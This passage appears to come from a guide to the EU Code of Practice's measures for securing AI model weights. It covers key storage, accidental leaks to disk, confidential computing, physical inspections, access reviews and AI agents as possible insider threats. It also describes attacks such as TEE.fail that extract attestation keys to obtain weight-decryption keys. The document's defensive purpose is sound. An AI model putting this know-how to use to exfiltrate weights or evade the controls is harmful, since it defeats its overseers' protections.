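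Managing 2,000 TPMs is harder. Each TPM holds its own secrets, so the provider has to prepare 2,000 separately locked copies of every data key the fleet uses. A firmware update changes the start-up values, and the TPM then withholds the key until someone locks it again under the new values or supplies a signed policy that approves them. If a circuit board fails, its TPM's secrets are lost, so the provider needs another copy of the key elsewhere. Many TPMs are also separate chips that send the released key to the processor along wires on the board. Researchers have read disk-encryption keys off those wires with inexpensive equipment. TPMs can encrypt this traffic, but only if the software requests it.

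Several virtual machines can share one physical server, and each can move to another server while running. Cloud companies therefore offer virtual TPMs, software that gives each virtual machine the functions of a physical TPM. A virtual TPM moves with its machine and works with ordinary tools. However, its secrets are only as safe as the host system, and an administrator may be able to read them unless special hardware prevents this. A virtual TPM also fits the Code's wording poorly if "TPM" means a physical component, though a provider that rents virtual machines may have no other option.

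An HSM keeps the wrapping key in one guarded place. The provider can log every unwrapping, refuse requests from a server that has gone missing, and erase a key when it retires a model. The provider can also enforce "legitimate use" by releasing data keys only to approved training, evaluation, conversion and serving jobs. A server needs the key only when it loads the model, so a request at any other time should trigger an alert. However, HSMs cost far more than TPMs, and if all of them become unreachable, no server can start. They also protect little against an attacker who has taken over an approved server, because the attacker can request the data key as that server.

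Cloud key services offer much the same thing for rent. The cloud company runs the HSMs and handles replication and logging, and the customer sets permissions. This suits a server fleet whose size changes from day to day. However, a single mistaken permission can give the wrong account access to a key. If the same company stores both the weights and the keys, a serious breach there could expose both. Some services can use keys that stay in the customer's own HSM, but the customer then has to keep that HSM available, or its servers lose access to the weights.

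For a large fleet, the best arrangement is probably to keep the wrapping keys in HSMs and use a TPM in each server to prove the server's identity and start-up state. This gives the provider central logging and a way to cut off a stolen machine, which TPMs alone do not offer. The arrangement departs from the listed measure, so the provider has to justify it in its Model Report.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

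On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, during tests of unreleased models, each company had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods now used to secure internet traffic. The flaws are mathematical and not programming errors, so users will have to replace the affected algorithms rather than patch their software. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both are withholding their methods.

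On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies had already disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the discovery new and valid, but declined to identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

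NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it was confident in the post-quantum standards, after assessing results that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks NIST was referring only to separate, published work by Anthropic on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. The companies' statement, issued two days after NIST's, directly covers the undisclosed findings, which NIST's may not.

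None of these bodies has named the affected algorithms. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one X25519 uses, are broken or much weaker than expected. His main evidence is the NSA advisory's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems, which includes all elliptic curves for key agreement except two larger ones and leaves out RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, objects that the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the larger curve P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. The objection is strong, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether Valsorda is right.

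A provider therefore can't calculate a new security strength for any link in its chain, but it can treat the 112 bits for RSA-2048 and the 128 bits for X25519 as upper limits. It has less reason to doubt AES-256, because the post-quantum standards that governments now urge everyone to adopt replace public-key methods and keep AES. AI has made some progress against AES too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presents an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, which eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* identifies as AES-128 cut to seven rounds of scrambling. The full AES-128 has ten rounds and AES-256 has fourteen, and the attack affects no system in use.

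### Wrapped keys, recorded traffic and the move to post-quantum methods

If RSA were broken, every stored file whose data key the provider had wrapped with RSA would be exposed. Wrapping the data keys again with AES-256 protects the copies still under the provider's control, as long as the provider also destroys the old wrapped keys. If an intruder may have taken an old wrapped key without the file, the provider should encrypt the file again with a new data key, so that the stolen key can't decrypt it. If the intruder has both the file and its old wrapped key, the provider can't protect that copy. A provider that has wrapped its keys with AES-256 from the start avoids the problem.

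Recorded traffic is harder to deal with because, as Hurst points out, upgrading a connection next year does not protect traffic recorded today. An eavesdropper who wanted a whole model would have to capture and store about a terabyte, which is feasible on a link between data centres. Delivering an unwrapped data key takes only a few hundred bytes, and the key decrypts any copy of the encrypted file that the eavesdropper obtains later. Providers should first upgrade the connections that carry these keys.

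Model weights lose their value faster than diplomatic secrets. The Code's duty to protect them ends once a model is less capable than one anyone can download. If a recording of encrypted weights became readable only when large quantum computers arrived, perhaps in the 2030s, a model from 2026 would probably be obsolete by then. But an attack that worked on ordinary computers within a year or two would expose models still worth stealing.

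Valsorda recommends moving connections to X25519MLKEM768 because it is already widely available. This is sensible for the public internet, since a website can't choose its visitors' software. A model provider controls both ends of the connections between its own servers, so it can move straight to ML-KEM-1024 and also meet the Code's 256-bit figure.

Digital signatures need replacing too, because someone who could forge them could impersonate a key service or sign a malicious update for a server that holds decrypted weights, although forgery wouldn't help them exploit old recordings. Hurst notes that every machine that still trusts the old root certificate remains exposed, so adding new certificates isn't enough. Hardware may be the slowest part to change. Most TPMs now in service predate the post-quantum standards, and if a vendor can't update the algorithms in a chip, the provider has to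 replace the hardware.

Official timetables for moving to quantum-resistant encryption differ widely. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) mentions a CNSA 2.0 deadline of 1 January for US national security systems. The NSA has also published guidance for those systems and their contractors. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, it tells operators to find and remove several unapproved methods. The NCSC referred organisations to its existing timetable, under which they should finish the most important work on critical systems by 1 January 2031. A draft NIST timetable from 2024 would have ruled out RSA and elliptic curves after 2035, but NIST now plans a faster one.

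Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and to move critical systems earlier. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which eight companies issued, supports a faster move but sets no date. Five of the eight have signed the Code.

The Code sets no migration date, but Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to reassess its Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy has been or will be materially undermined. One example is security mitigations that are likely to become materially less effective. A signatory that relies on RSA or elliptic curves to protect its weights now has good reason to carry out that assessment without waiting for the annual one.

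### How decrypted weights reach a disk by accident

None of this cryptography helps if a server writes the decrypted weights to disk. Point (4) allows decryption only to non-persistent memory, but operating systems and serving software copy memory to disk for ordinary reasons, often by default.

Swapping is the most familiar way for weights in memory to end up on disk. When memory runs short, the operating system moves pages that programs haven't used recently to a reserved area of the disk. Weights in a graphics processor's own memory normally stay there, but a server often loads them into main memory first, and those pages can be swapped. A 64 GB swap area could hold 6.4% of a 1 TB model. Storing the weights in tmpfs, Linux's usual file system for keeping files in memory, doesn't rule this out, because Linux can swap its contents too. Engineers can turn swapping off, lock the relevant pages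 in memory, or encrypt the swap area with a key that disappears at shutdown.

Crashes can expose more of the weights at once. When a program fails, the system may save its memory to a file called a core dump so that engineers can find the fault. If the program held the whole model in main memory, the dump may contain all of it. Debugging tools for graphics processors can save those chips' memory too. Many companies automatically send dumps to a central debugging service, where more people can read them, and the register of copies does not list them. Providers can disable dumps on machines that load weights, or mark the memory that holds the weights so that dumps exclude it.

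Local caches are probably more common. A program that downloads a model may keep a decrypted copy in a cache folder to speed up the next start. Some serving software converts the weights on first use to suit the installed chips and saves the result. Taking a snapshot of a rented virtual machine or suspending it can write its entire memory to the host's storage, and no setting inside the virtual machine will prevent this.

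Encrypting the whole disk is a useful second defence, since it protects all these files from someone who removes the drive. It doesn't stop an intruder on the running server, where the system decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. A dump also loses this protection once it leaves the machine.

### Testing for leaks

Checking the settings will miss a cache that nobody knew about, so the provider should also look for actual leaks. It can build a test model of the normal size and format that contains a recognisable random pattern at least once in every 4 KB, the usual size of a memory page, so that any leaked page includes the pattern. A gigabyte of leaked pages would contain about 244,000 copies of it, so even a small leak is easy to find.

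The tester loads this model on a spare server through the normal production process, then provokes the conditions that cause leaks. These include filling the memory until the system would start swapping, crashing the serving program, crashing the operating system and restarting the service. The tester then searches the whole disk for the pattern, including space the file system lists as free, because deleted files may survive there. The search also has to cover the debugging service and, on a virtual machine, any snapshots.

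The search can miss the pattern and produce a false pass in three cases. If the disk is encrypted, the tester has to unlock it before searching. Many crash dumps are compressed, so the tester must unpack them first. If the serving software converts the weights to another number format, the pattern changes, and the tester needs to search for the converted version too. Deliberately saving one unencrypted piece of the test model shows whether the search works.

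A provider should repeat the test whenever it updates the operating system, the serving software or the crash-reporting tools, because an update can turn a default setting back on.

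## Protecting weights while the model runs

A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), methods of computing on encrypted data are still too slow to serve large models. The weights of a popular model may therefore stay readable in memory for weeks. The operating system can read that memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server among several virtual machines. Anyone who controls either can copy the weights without the decryption key.

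Point (5) of Appendix 4.2 addresses the protection of weights in use through confidential computing "as appropriate", in hardware-based, attested trusted execution environments (TEEs). Point (6) covers physical access to the machines. Neither measure works well alone, because someone with physical access to a server can defeat its TEE, and physical security doesn't stop an intruder who gets in over the network.

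### How a TEE protects a running model

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the main TEE technologies for servers, both protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never receives, and blocks debugging tools that could read or alter the programs inside. It can also sign an attestation of the software the machine started with.

Most of a model's arithmetic runs on accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. Some accelerators have a confidential mode with built-in encryption and attestation. An accelerator without one can be reserved for the protected virtual machine, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

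The following sequence combines their reference design with the order of checks in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*:

1. The host launches a virtual machine from an image that contains the operating system and the serving program. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and records hashes of the software it loads.
2. Each GPU starts in confidential mode, which disables performance counters and debugging, and opens an encrypted connection to the virtual machine.
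3. The virtual machine generates a temporary key pair and collects attestations from the processor and every GPU. The processor's attestation includes the temporary public key, which ties that key to this machine.
4. A key service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the hashes and firmware versions with an approved list. It rejects any machine in debug mode.
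5. If everything matches, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back. The host relays the message but can't read it.
6. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them in protected memory and sends them to the GPUs over the encrypted connection.
7. At shutdown, the processor discards the memory key, and the GPUs clear their memory before another user can have them.

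The temporary key pair in step 3 can also fall below 256-bit security, since it usually uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography.

Attestation identifies the running program but does not show that it is safe. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists dangers that its confidential mode does not cover, including a malicious image, flaws in the serving code and a compromised administrator of the key service. An image with a hidden upload function would pass every check if someone had approved it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which two teams compile the same source code separately and confirm that the results are identical. They also suggest a generic program that can load any model and contains no secrets. Such a program rarely changes, so reviewers have fewer versions to approve.

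The approved list needs maintenance too. If it still includes an old image with a known flaw, an attacker can start that image, receive the key because the image is approved, and then exploit the flaw. An administrator who can edit the list can add their own program, so each change should need a second person's approval.

### What the hardware supports in 2026

NVIDIA's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first GPU with a confidential mode. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, for up to eight GPUs in one server. Eight Blackwell B200 GPUs together have about 1.46 TB of usable memory, so a 1 TB model fits in one protected server.

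Weights are harder to protect when a model runs on GPUs in several servers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different servers, so the data has to pass through each server's main processor, which is much slower. This affects large training runs and some serving systems that split their work between servers.

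NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the platform encrypts every connection among the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. It has entered production, but most existing clusters use older chips.

Less public information is available about other companies' accelerators. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's TPUs did not support confidential computing as of an October 2025 workshop. In November 2025, Google launched Private AI Compute, which processes phone users' data on TPUs in what the company calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. This does not mean that cloud customers can rent attested TPUs. In a later product announcement, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), Google offers confidential machines with NVIDIA GPUs but doesn't mention TPUs.

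Amazon's Trainium servers use the AWS Nitro System, which isolates virtual machines and, by design, gives AWS staff no way to log in to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat Nitro as a form of confidential computing for ordinary processors. A provider relying on Nitro would also need evidence about the Trainium accelerator itself, in particular whether it encrypts the weights it receives and can attest to its own firmware.

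### What confidential computing costs

Published measurements of the performance loss range from almost nothing to more than a third of a server's output. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found under 1% added delay on an H100 with long inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found much larger losses on the same type of chip. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested the newer B200 with several models and software configurations, and NVIDIA tested its own B300.

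In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and throughput is the number of tokens a system produces per second.

| Test | Hardware | Model | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy Research | One H100 | Qwen-32B | Inputs of about 8,000 tokens | Under 1% more delay |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% less throughput |
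| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | About 3% less throughput |
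| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 41-billion-weight model | Training with 16-bit numbers | Steps take 13% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 41-billion-weight model | Training with 8-bit numbers | Steps take 24% longer |

NVIDIA's headline promises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 test settings reached that figure.

In confidential mode, the GPU does arithmetic at nearly full speed, and the delay comes mostly from communication. Confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds each time the main processor gives a GPU a piece of work. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, this happened about 185 times per step of text generation, adding roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Bundling the work into fewer, larger instructions removes most of the delay. So does copying finished tokens in a background task, because confidential mode otherwise makes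 the GPU wait for each copy.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers by 11–18%, a slowdown that software can't remove. This traffic is heaviest while the model processes a prompt, so throughput falls most when answers are short. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% of its throughput with 256-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss with 2,048-token answers to 1.5%, and still gave 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

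For the fleet of 2,000 servers in the earlier example, a 3% loss would require about 62 extra servers, and a 15% loss about 353. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity at first for a single-H100 service like theirs, then testing with real traffic. They also found that the larger of their two models reached its limit at a lower load in confidential mode, so a test with few users would underestimate the capacity needed.

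Encrypting transfers to the GPU also slows start-up. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers at between 3.5 and about 10 GB a second in different tests, compared with 51.6 GB a second without encryption. If eight GPUs each load an eighth of a 1 TB model, loading takes 13 to 36 seconds instead of about 2.4. The delay matters little for a server that runs for weeks, but more for one that starts during a surge in traffic.

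### Anthropic's design and later deployments

In their 2025 paper, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) proposed a design for future systems. They did not report that Anthropic's models already ran this way. For models whose theft would be most dangerous, they follow RAND's advice to generate and keep the key protecting the weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that a cloud administrator could not release it by changing permissions. This is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage, and a key held only in memory is lost when the machine stops.

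The paper also suggests keeping the key service offline except when an approved server needs to load the model. This suits a research model that runs occasionally, but a large public service starts servers all day, so its key service could rarely be offline.

Several commercial systems have since adopted the same approach. According to the *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a Canadian model developer, its Model Vault Encrypted service runs models in confidential virtual machines and uses Intel's attestation service, so the cloud company does not verify its own machines. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a product from Dell and SpaceXAI that protects a model's weights on customers' premises. In such deployments the provider has to guard against the customer, who controls physical access to the servers.

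Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing users' requests privately, to Google Cloud. Lugani and Narjala describe a combination of Intel TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's security chip. Apple aims to protect users' data, but the same measures make the weights harder to steal. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* makes this point about private AI services generally, and gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch one by mid-2027.

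### What recent attacks showed

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on servers with DDR5, the current standard for server memory. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Intel and AMD's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so an observer can recognise repetitions and work out secrets from them. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost less than $1,000. Earlier research had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000.

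Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier and worked on the older DDR4 memory. All three require physical access to the server.

TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. A thief with such a key can sign a false attestation for an unprotected machine. The researchers used false attestations to run GPU workloads outside a TEE while passing NVIDIA's checks. The key can come from any genuine processor, including one in a server the thief has bought, so the thief need not enter the provider's data centre. A key service that trusts every genuine Intel processor might then send the data key to the thief's machine. The thief would still need a connection to the key service and a copy of the encrypted weights.

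The provider can close this route by approving individual processors. The certificate behind an attestation identifies the chip that signed it, and the key service can check that chip against the provider's register of machines. The thief then has to extract a key from one of the provider's own servers, so restricting access to the data centre again helps protect the weights.

SC Media reports that Intel and AMD plan no fixes for TEE.fail. Both companies consider physical attacks outside the scope of what their trusted execution environments (TEEs) protect against. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks from its scope, along with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing or patterns in encrypted memory.

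Other attacks need only control of the host's software. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD's TEE, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. In January 2026, researchers at the German security centre CISPA disclosed StackWarp, another software attack on AMD's TEE. AMD issued firmware updates, but such updates help only if the key service refuses machines whose attestations show old firmware.

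A thief who could forge attestation signatures would not need to steal an attestation key. Intel signs TDX attestations with a 256-bit elliptic curve algorithm, and Valsorda suspects that the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 affect algorithms of this type. If he is right, a provider could not rely on the signature alone, even for a processor on its approved list. It would also need to check the server's identity over a connection that uses post-quantum cryptography, and limit which networks can reach the key service.

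Despite these flaws, TEEs make theft considerably harder. On an ordinary server, an administrator can remotely copy the weights from memory with a standard debugging tool. On a fully patched server with a TEE, the administrator would probably need a new software flaw or physical access. Physical access takes time and leaves evidence, though someone has to look for it.

### Controlling a building that someone else owns

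The entry limits and inspections in point (6) cover data centres and "other sensitive working environments", which would include an office where engineers can open weight files directly.

A signatory that rents data centre space and installs its own servers can put them in a locked cage, choose who may enter and inspect the machines itself. One that rents servers from a cloud provider usually can't send its staff into the building. The Code does not specify who must carry out the inspections, so those done by the data centre operator can count, but the signatory remains responsible for the result and needs a contractual right to check it.

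A useful contract would cover at least the following:

- **Staff lists:** The operator limits entry to the rooms with the provider's servers, keeps a current list of the people allowed in and removes leavers the same day. If it won't share names for privacy reasons, it can give the provider the number of people in each role and show an auditor the full list.
- **Visitors:** Employees escort repair technicians and other outsiders, and record which machines they opened.
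- **Inspections:** The contract sets a schedule and requires a written record of each inspection, including what the inspectors found.
- **Incidents:** The operator reports unexplained entries and opened servers within a fixed number of hours.
- **Verification:** The provider may send an independent auditor and arrange tests in which a team tries to get in or plant a harmless device. Samwald and colleagues include frequent testing of physical access among the Code's other security measures.

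AWS's service terms include its restrictions on staff access to Nitro machines, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an outside security company has reviewed the design. This is good evidence that AWS staff can't log in to a customer's machine, but little evidence about who can physically reach the server and open it.

General security certificates have a similar limit. An auditor may test a sample of door records and confirm that former employees' badges were revoked, without checking whether anyone opened a server that holds weights. The provider learns more by comparing door records, repair tickets and server outages. Fitting a device between a processor and its memory normally requires switching the server off. So if a server goes down for 20 minutes with no repair ticket while someone is in the room, the operator should take it out of service and check inside for such a device before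 the server receives the key again.

Routine walks through the server room may reveal a stranger or an unknown laptop, but finding a device under a memory module requires opening the server. If servers are opened and inspected yearly, a device planted at a random time would remain for six months on average. Quarterly inspections would reduce that to about six weeks. An attacker may need much less time than that to extract a key, so inspecting a server after every unexplained outage is probably more valuable than more frequent routine inspections. Opening all 2,000 servers each quarter would also give many more people a reason to handle them.

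### When a provider could leave confidential computing out

The words "as appropriate" qualify only the listed measure, so a provider that leaves out confidential computing must still achieve the objective by other means. The provider must also explain in its Model Report how its security meets the Security Goal. It would therefore gain little by arguing that, because the measure applies only where appropriate, it has not departed from the measure and owes no formal justification for an alternative.

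The Code defines "appropriate" by reference to best practices, the state of the art and methods beyond it. Best practice means what providers of systemic-risk models accept as most effective, so a measure that few of them use may not yet qualify. But providers will often have to match the state of the art, which goes further, so they can't easily justify omitting a measure because competitors have been slow to adopt it.

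A provider serving a model on recent NVIDIA chips would struggle to justify omitting confidential computing. Major cloud companies offer the equipment, and the performance loss is a few per cent with suitable software. Under the Code's recitals, more efficient alternatives are welcome only if they are at least as secure. A 35% loss with standard software is a reason to adapt the software, and might justify a short delay while engineers do so.

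A provider that owns its data centres still has a reason to use a TEE, even if it has no outside operator to guard against, because every Security Goal must cover insiders. A TEE separates the people who run the servers from those who approve the code, so a single dishonest administrator can't simply copy the memory. The case for a TEE is weaker if very few people can administer the servers and every administrative session needs two of them.

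Unsuitable hardware is a better reason, because a provider that serves its model on accelerators without attested TEEs can't add them with a software update. It could instead remove remote login from the host, allow only signed software to start and reserve the machines for one model. These controls could meet the objective if an independent test showed that no single administrator could read the memory. They would be weaker than attested TEEs against an intruder who found a flaw in the host. The provider should say in its Model Report when it expects to have chips that support attested TEEs.

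The case for an exception is strongest for training. The measured slowdown is larger and would extend a 90-day run to about 102 days with 16-bit numbers or 112 days with 8-bit numbers. Asad and Grunseid measured only eight GPUs, whereas the largest runs use many thousands across separate servers, where confidential mode blocks direct transfers, so the slowdown there could be far larger. Confidential mode also disables the tools engineers use to find out why a GPU is slow, because those tools could reveal protected data.

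These reasons apply more to the large pre-training run than to later work. Fine-tuning and evaluation often fit on one server, where the protection is available, and the weights are more valuable by then. Signatories may phase in the controls, so a provider could train early versions without TEEs and require them for everything after pre-training. That would leave the weights without TEE protection in the last weeks of pre-training, when the model may already be more capable than any open one. The provider would then have to rely on an isolated cluster, a short list of administrators and strict control of the building. Once it trains on racks that encrypt all their internal connections, it should measure the overhead again, because the result from an eight-GPU server will no longer be a good reason to train without TEEs.

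## Deciding which people and programs may reach the weights

Encryption and protected hardware keep out people without permission to use the weights, but they do much less against someone who has permission or has taken over an authorised person's account. Point (1) of Appendix 4.3 therefore requires the provider to authorise only the people and software that need access. The provider must enforce this with multi-factor authentication, which requires at least two independent proofs of identity, and check the authorisations at least every six months. Point (4) also requires the provider to limit the number of people with non-hardened access.

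### What counts as non-hardened access

The Code's glossary defines neither "interface-access" nor "non-hardened". Point (3) gives a limit on output rate as an example of hardening, so hardening seems to mean restricting what can come out through an interface, whoever is using it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead mentions "limiting unmonitored internal access to model weights". Requiring only monitoring is a weaker standard, because an alert may come too late to stop someone from copying the weights.

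| Kind of access | What a dishonest user or an account thief could do | Hardened? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the raw file | Copy the model | No |
| Running code on a machine that holds decrypted weights | Add a few lines that save the weights or send them elsewhere | No, unless the machine blocks every other way out |
| Changing the weights | Damage the model or plant hidden behaviour | Only if a fixed program makes the change and never reveals the weights |
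| Querying the model through a narrow interface | See the model's answers | Yes |
| Administering permissions | Grant themselves any of the above | No |

Administrators are easy to overlook when listing who can reach the weights, because most of them never open a weight file. Appendix 4.4 supports including them, since its background checks cover people with access to the systems that manage permissions as well as people who can read or write the weights. Engineers who run the servers belong on the list too. OpenAI warns in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* that an intruder who compromises the infrastructure that makes weights available can probably steal them.

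A provider should count people who can read only archived weights together with those who can access weights in use. The opening sentence of Appendix 4.3 refers to weights "while in use", so a narrow reading would exclude the first group. But they could copy the model just as easily, and Appendix 4.2 already requires access management for stored copies.

### From a list of roles to a permission that expires

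The Code doesn't prescribe a procedure. A sound one has seven steps:

1. The provider lists the roles that involve the weights and the tasks in each.
2. It grants each role the least access that works. Someone measuring how often a model refuses requests needs only the narrow interface. Someone looking for faulty values can often use a tool that reports each layer's average and range.
3. It issues permissions on request, for a named version of the model and a few hours at a time.
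4. It requires a second person's approval for every raw read.
5. It logs who requested access, who approved it, which file they read and how much of it, on a system that neither of them can edit.
6. It reviews all permissions at least every six months.
7. It revokes access on the day someone leaves or changes jobs, and closes any open sessions.

For multi-factor authentication, a physical security key resists phishing better than a code typed from a phone. A fake login page can pass the code on to the real site, but the key signs a message that includes the website's address, so a signature made for the fake site doesn't work on the real one. After login, however, the computer holds a session token, and a thief who copies it can get in without either factor. The provider should tie tokens to the device and require a fresh touch of the security key before each raw read.

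A provider may need two-person approval to meet its Security Goal, which must cover insiders, even though Appendix 4 does not list this control. The key service should enforce it by withholding the data key for a raw read until two people have signed the request with their own security keys. If the approval is only a ticket in an office tool, an administrator can skip it. The second person should work in another team and know enough to question the request.

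Suppose 60 people can read raw weights, and each account has an independent 0.5% chance of being hijacked in a year. The chance that an attacker gets at least one account is 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26%. If every raw read needs two accounts, the attacker must hijack at least two, and the chance falls to about 3.7%. Cutting the group to 12 people without two-person approval gives 5.8%, and doing both gives about 0.16%. The real figures would be higher, because one phishing campaign can compromise several accounts at once.

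Two-person approval fails if the two people collude, or if the second person approves so many requests that they stop reading them. It also doesn't control what happens to the weights after someone reads the raw file, so the file should open only on a managed machine that can't send it out.

### A six-month review with 400 accounts

Suppose a provider's permission system lists 400 accounts with some access to the weights. Of these, 340 can only query the model through a narrow interface, and 60 can read raw files. Programs use 12 of those 60 as service accounts, so 48 people appear to have non-hardened access. Reviewers then look for people who could reach the weights by other routes.

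| Route to the weights | People found | Already counted | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct permission to read raw files | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Membership of an inherited group | 45 | 15 | 78 |
| Control of a service account | 70 | 38 | 110 |
| Emergency access | 10 | 6 | 114 |
| Administration of permissions | 9 | 3 | 120 |

The true total is 120 people, two and a half times the first count.

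People can inherit access to the weights when someone puts one group inside another. For example, if an administrator added a project team to the storage engineers' group two years ago, everyone who has joined that team since then can read the weights, though a report of direct permissions doesn't list them.

Service accounts also hide who is using the weights. A training job reads the weights under its own service account, and anyone who can change the job's code can use that account's permissions. The storage log then shows the account's name, not the engineer's.

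Emergency access lets on-call engineers bypass the normal approval service when it fails. Otherwise, an outage could lock out the people who need to fix it. Emergency permissions are usually inactive, so a list of active permissions may omit them. Each use should alert the security team, which should then replace the emergency credentials.

The reviewers now decide who keeps access. In this example, 14 of the 120 have moved to other work and 41 haven't used their access in six months, so they lose it. Another 35 use it only for tasks a fixed tool could do, so they switch to the tool. The remaining 30 keep non-hardened access but have to request it each time. The reviewers also disable three service accounts that have run nothing since the last review.

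Six months is a long time between access reviews. If five people a month stop needing access and nobody removes it, 30 people will have unnecessary access by the next review, and about 15 will on average. Linking permissions to personnel records removes access immediately after most job changes, and setting permissions to expire after a few hours removes it in the remaining cases.

A manager who receives a list of 120 names may approve them all. It is safer to remove each person's access unless the manager gives a reason to keep it, and to show when each person last used it. The security team can also add a fictitious employee to the list to see whether the manager notices.

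### How much tight limits slow research

The Code sets no maximum for point (4), so each provider must choose one and be ready to defend it. Researchers can reasonably object to a low number. They often can't predict which weights they will need to inspect, and a fault in a training run may leave thousands of chips idle while an engineer waits for approval. If 60 people each make two requests a week and wait 20 minutes for each, together they lose 40 working hours a week. Researchers who study how models work internally would wait most often, so the limits could slow safety research in particular. Frustrated staff may also share accounts or keep private copies, which is worse than giving more people proper permissions.

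Better tools resolve much of this objection. If engineers can get common statistics and run standard tests without opening the weight file, fewer of them need direct access to it. Researchers can also develop methods on models that Commitment 6 exempts because they are weaker than the best open-weight model, and use the protected model only for final experiments. For urgent faults, an approver on call at all hours can keep the wait for access to a few minutes.

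These replies hold only if the tools exist before the provider removes access. A provider should measure how long people wait for approval and which requests recur, then build tools for the recurring requests. It should not raise the limit just because approvals are slow, since adding approvers or tools would shorten the wait with less exposure of the weights.

### Programs that log in without a person

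As worded, point (1) requires multi-factor authentication for software too. A program can't touch a security key, and many programs use a single secret, such as an API key, that works for anyone who copies it. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credits. That key gave access only to public models, but a similar key for a provider's weight storage could have exposed the weights.

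A server can instead prove its identity and its start-up state, as it does to obtain a data key, and receive a credential that expires within minutes. An attacker who copies a configuration file gains no lasting access, because the file contains no permanent secret.

The two proofs are not fully independent, since both come from the same machine, and an intruder who takes over the running program can use both. A provider should therefore justify this arrangement in its Model Report as an alternative to multi-factor authentication. For training jobs, the provider can also require a person to start each run with a security key, but this doesn't suit a public service whose servers restart at all hours.

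### AI agents as users

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, for example by writing and running research code. Point (4) limits the number of "people", so agents with raw access don't count towards the limit. The point's objective is broader, because insider threats include AI models and accidental leaks. Agents are software, so the provider must also explicitly authorise them under point (1).

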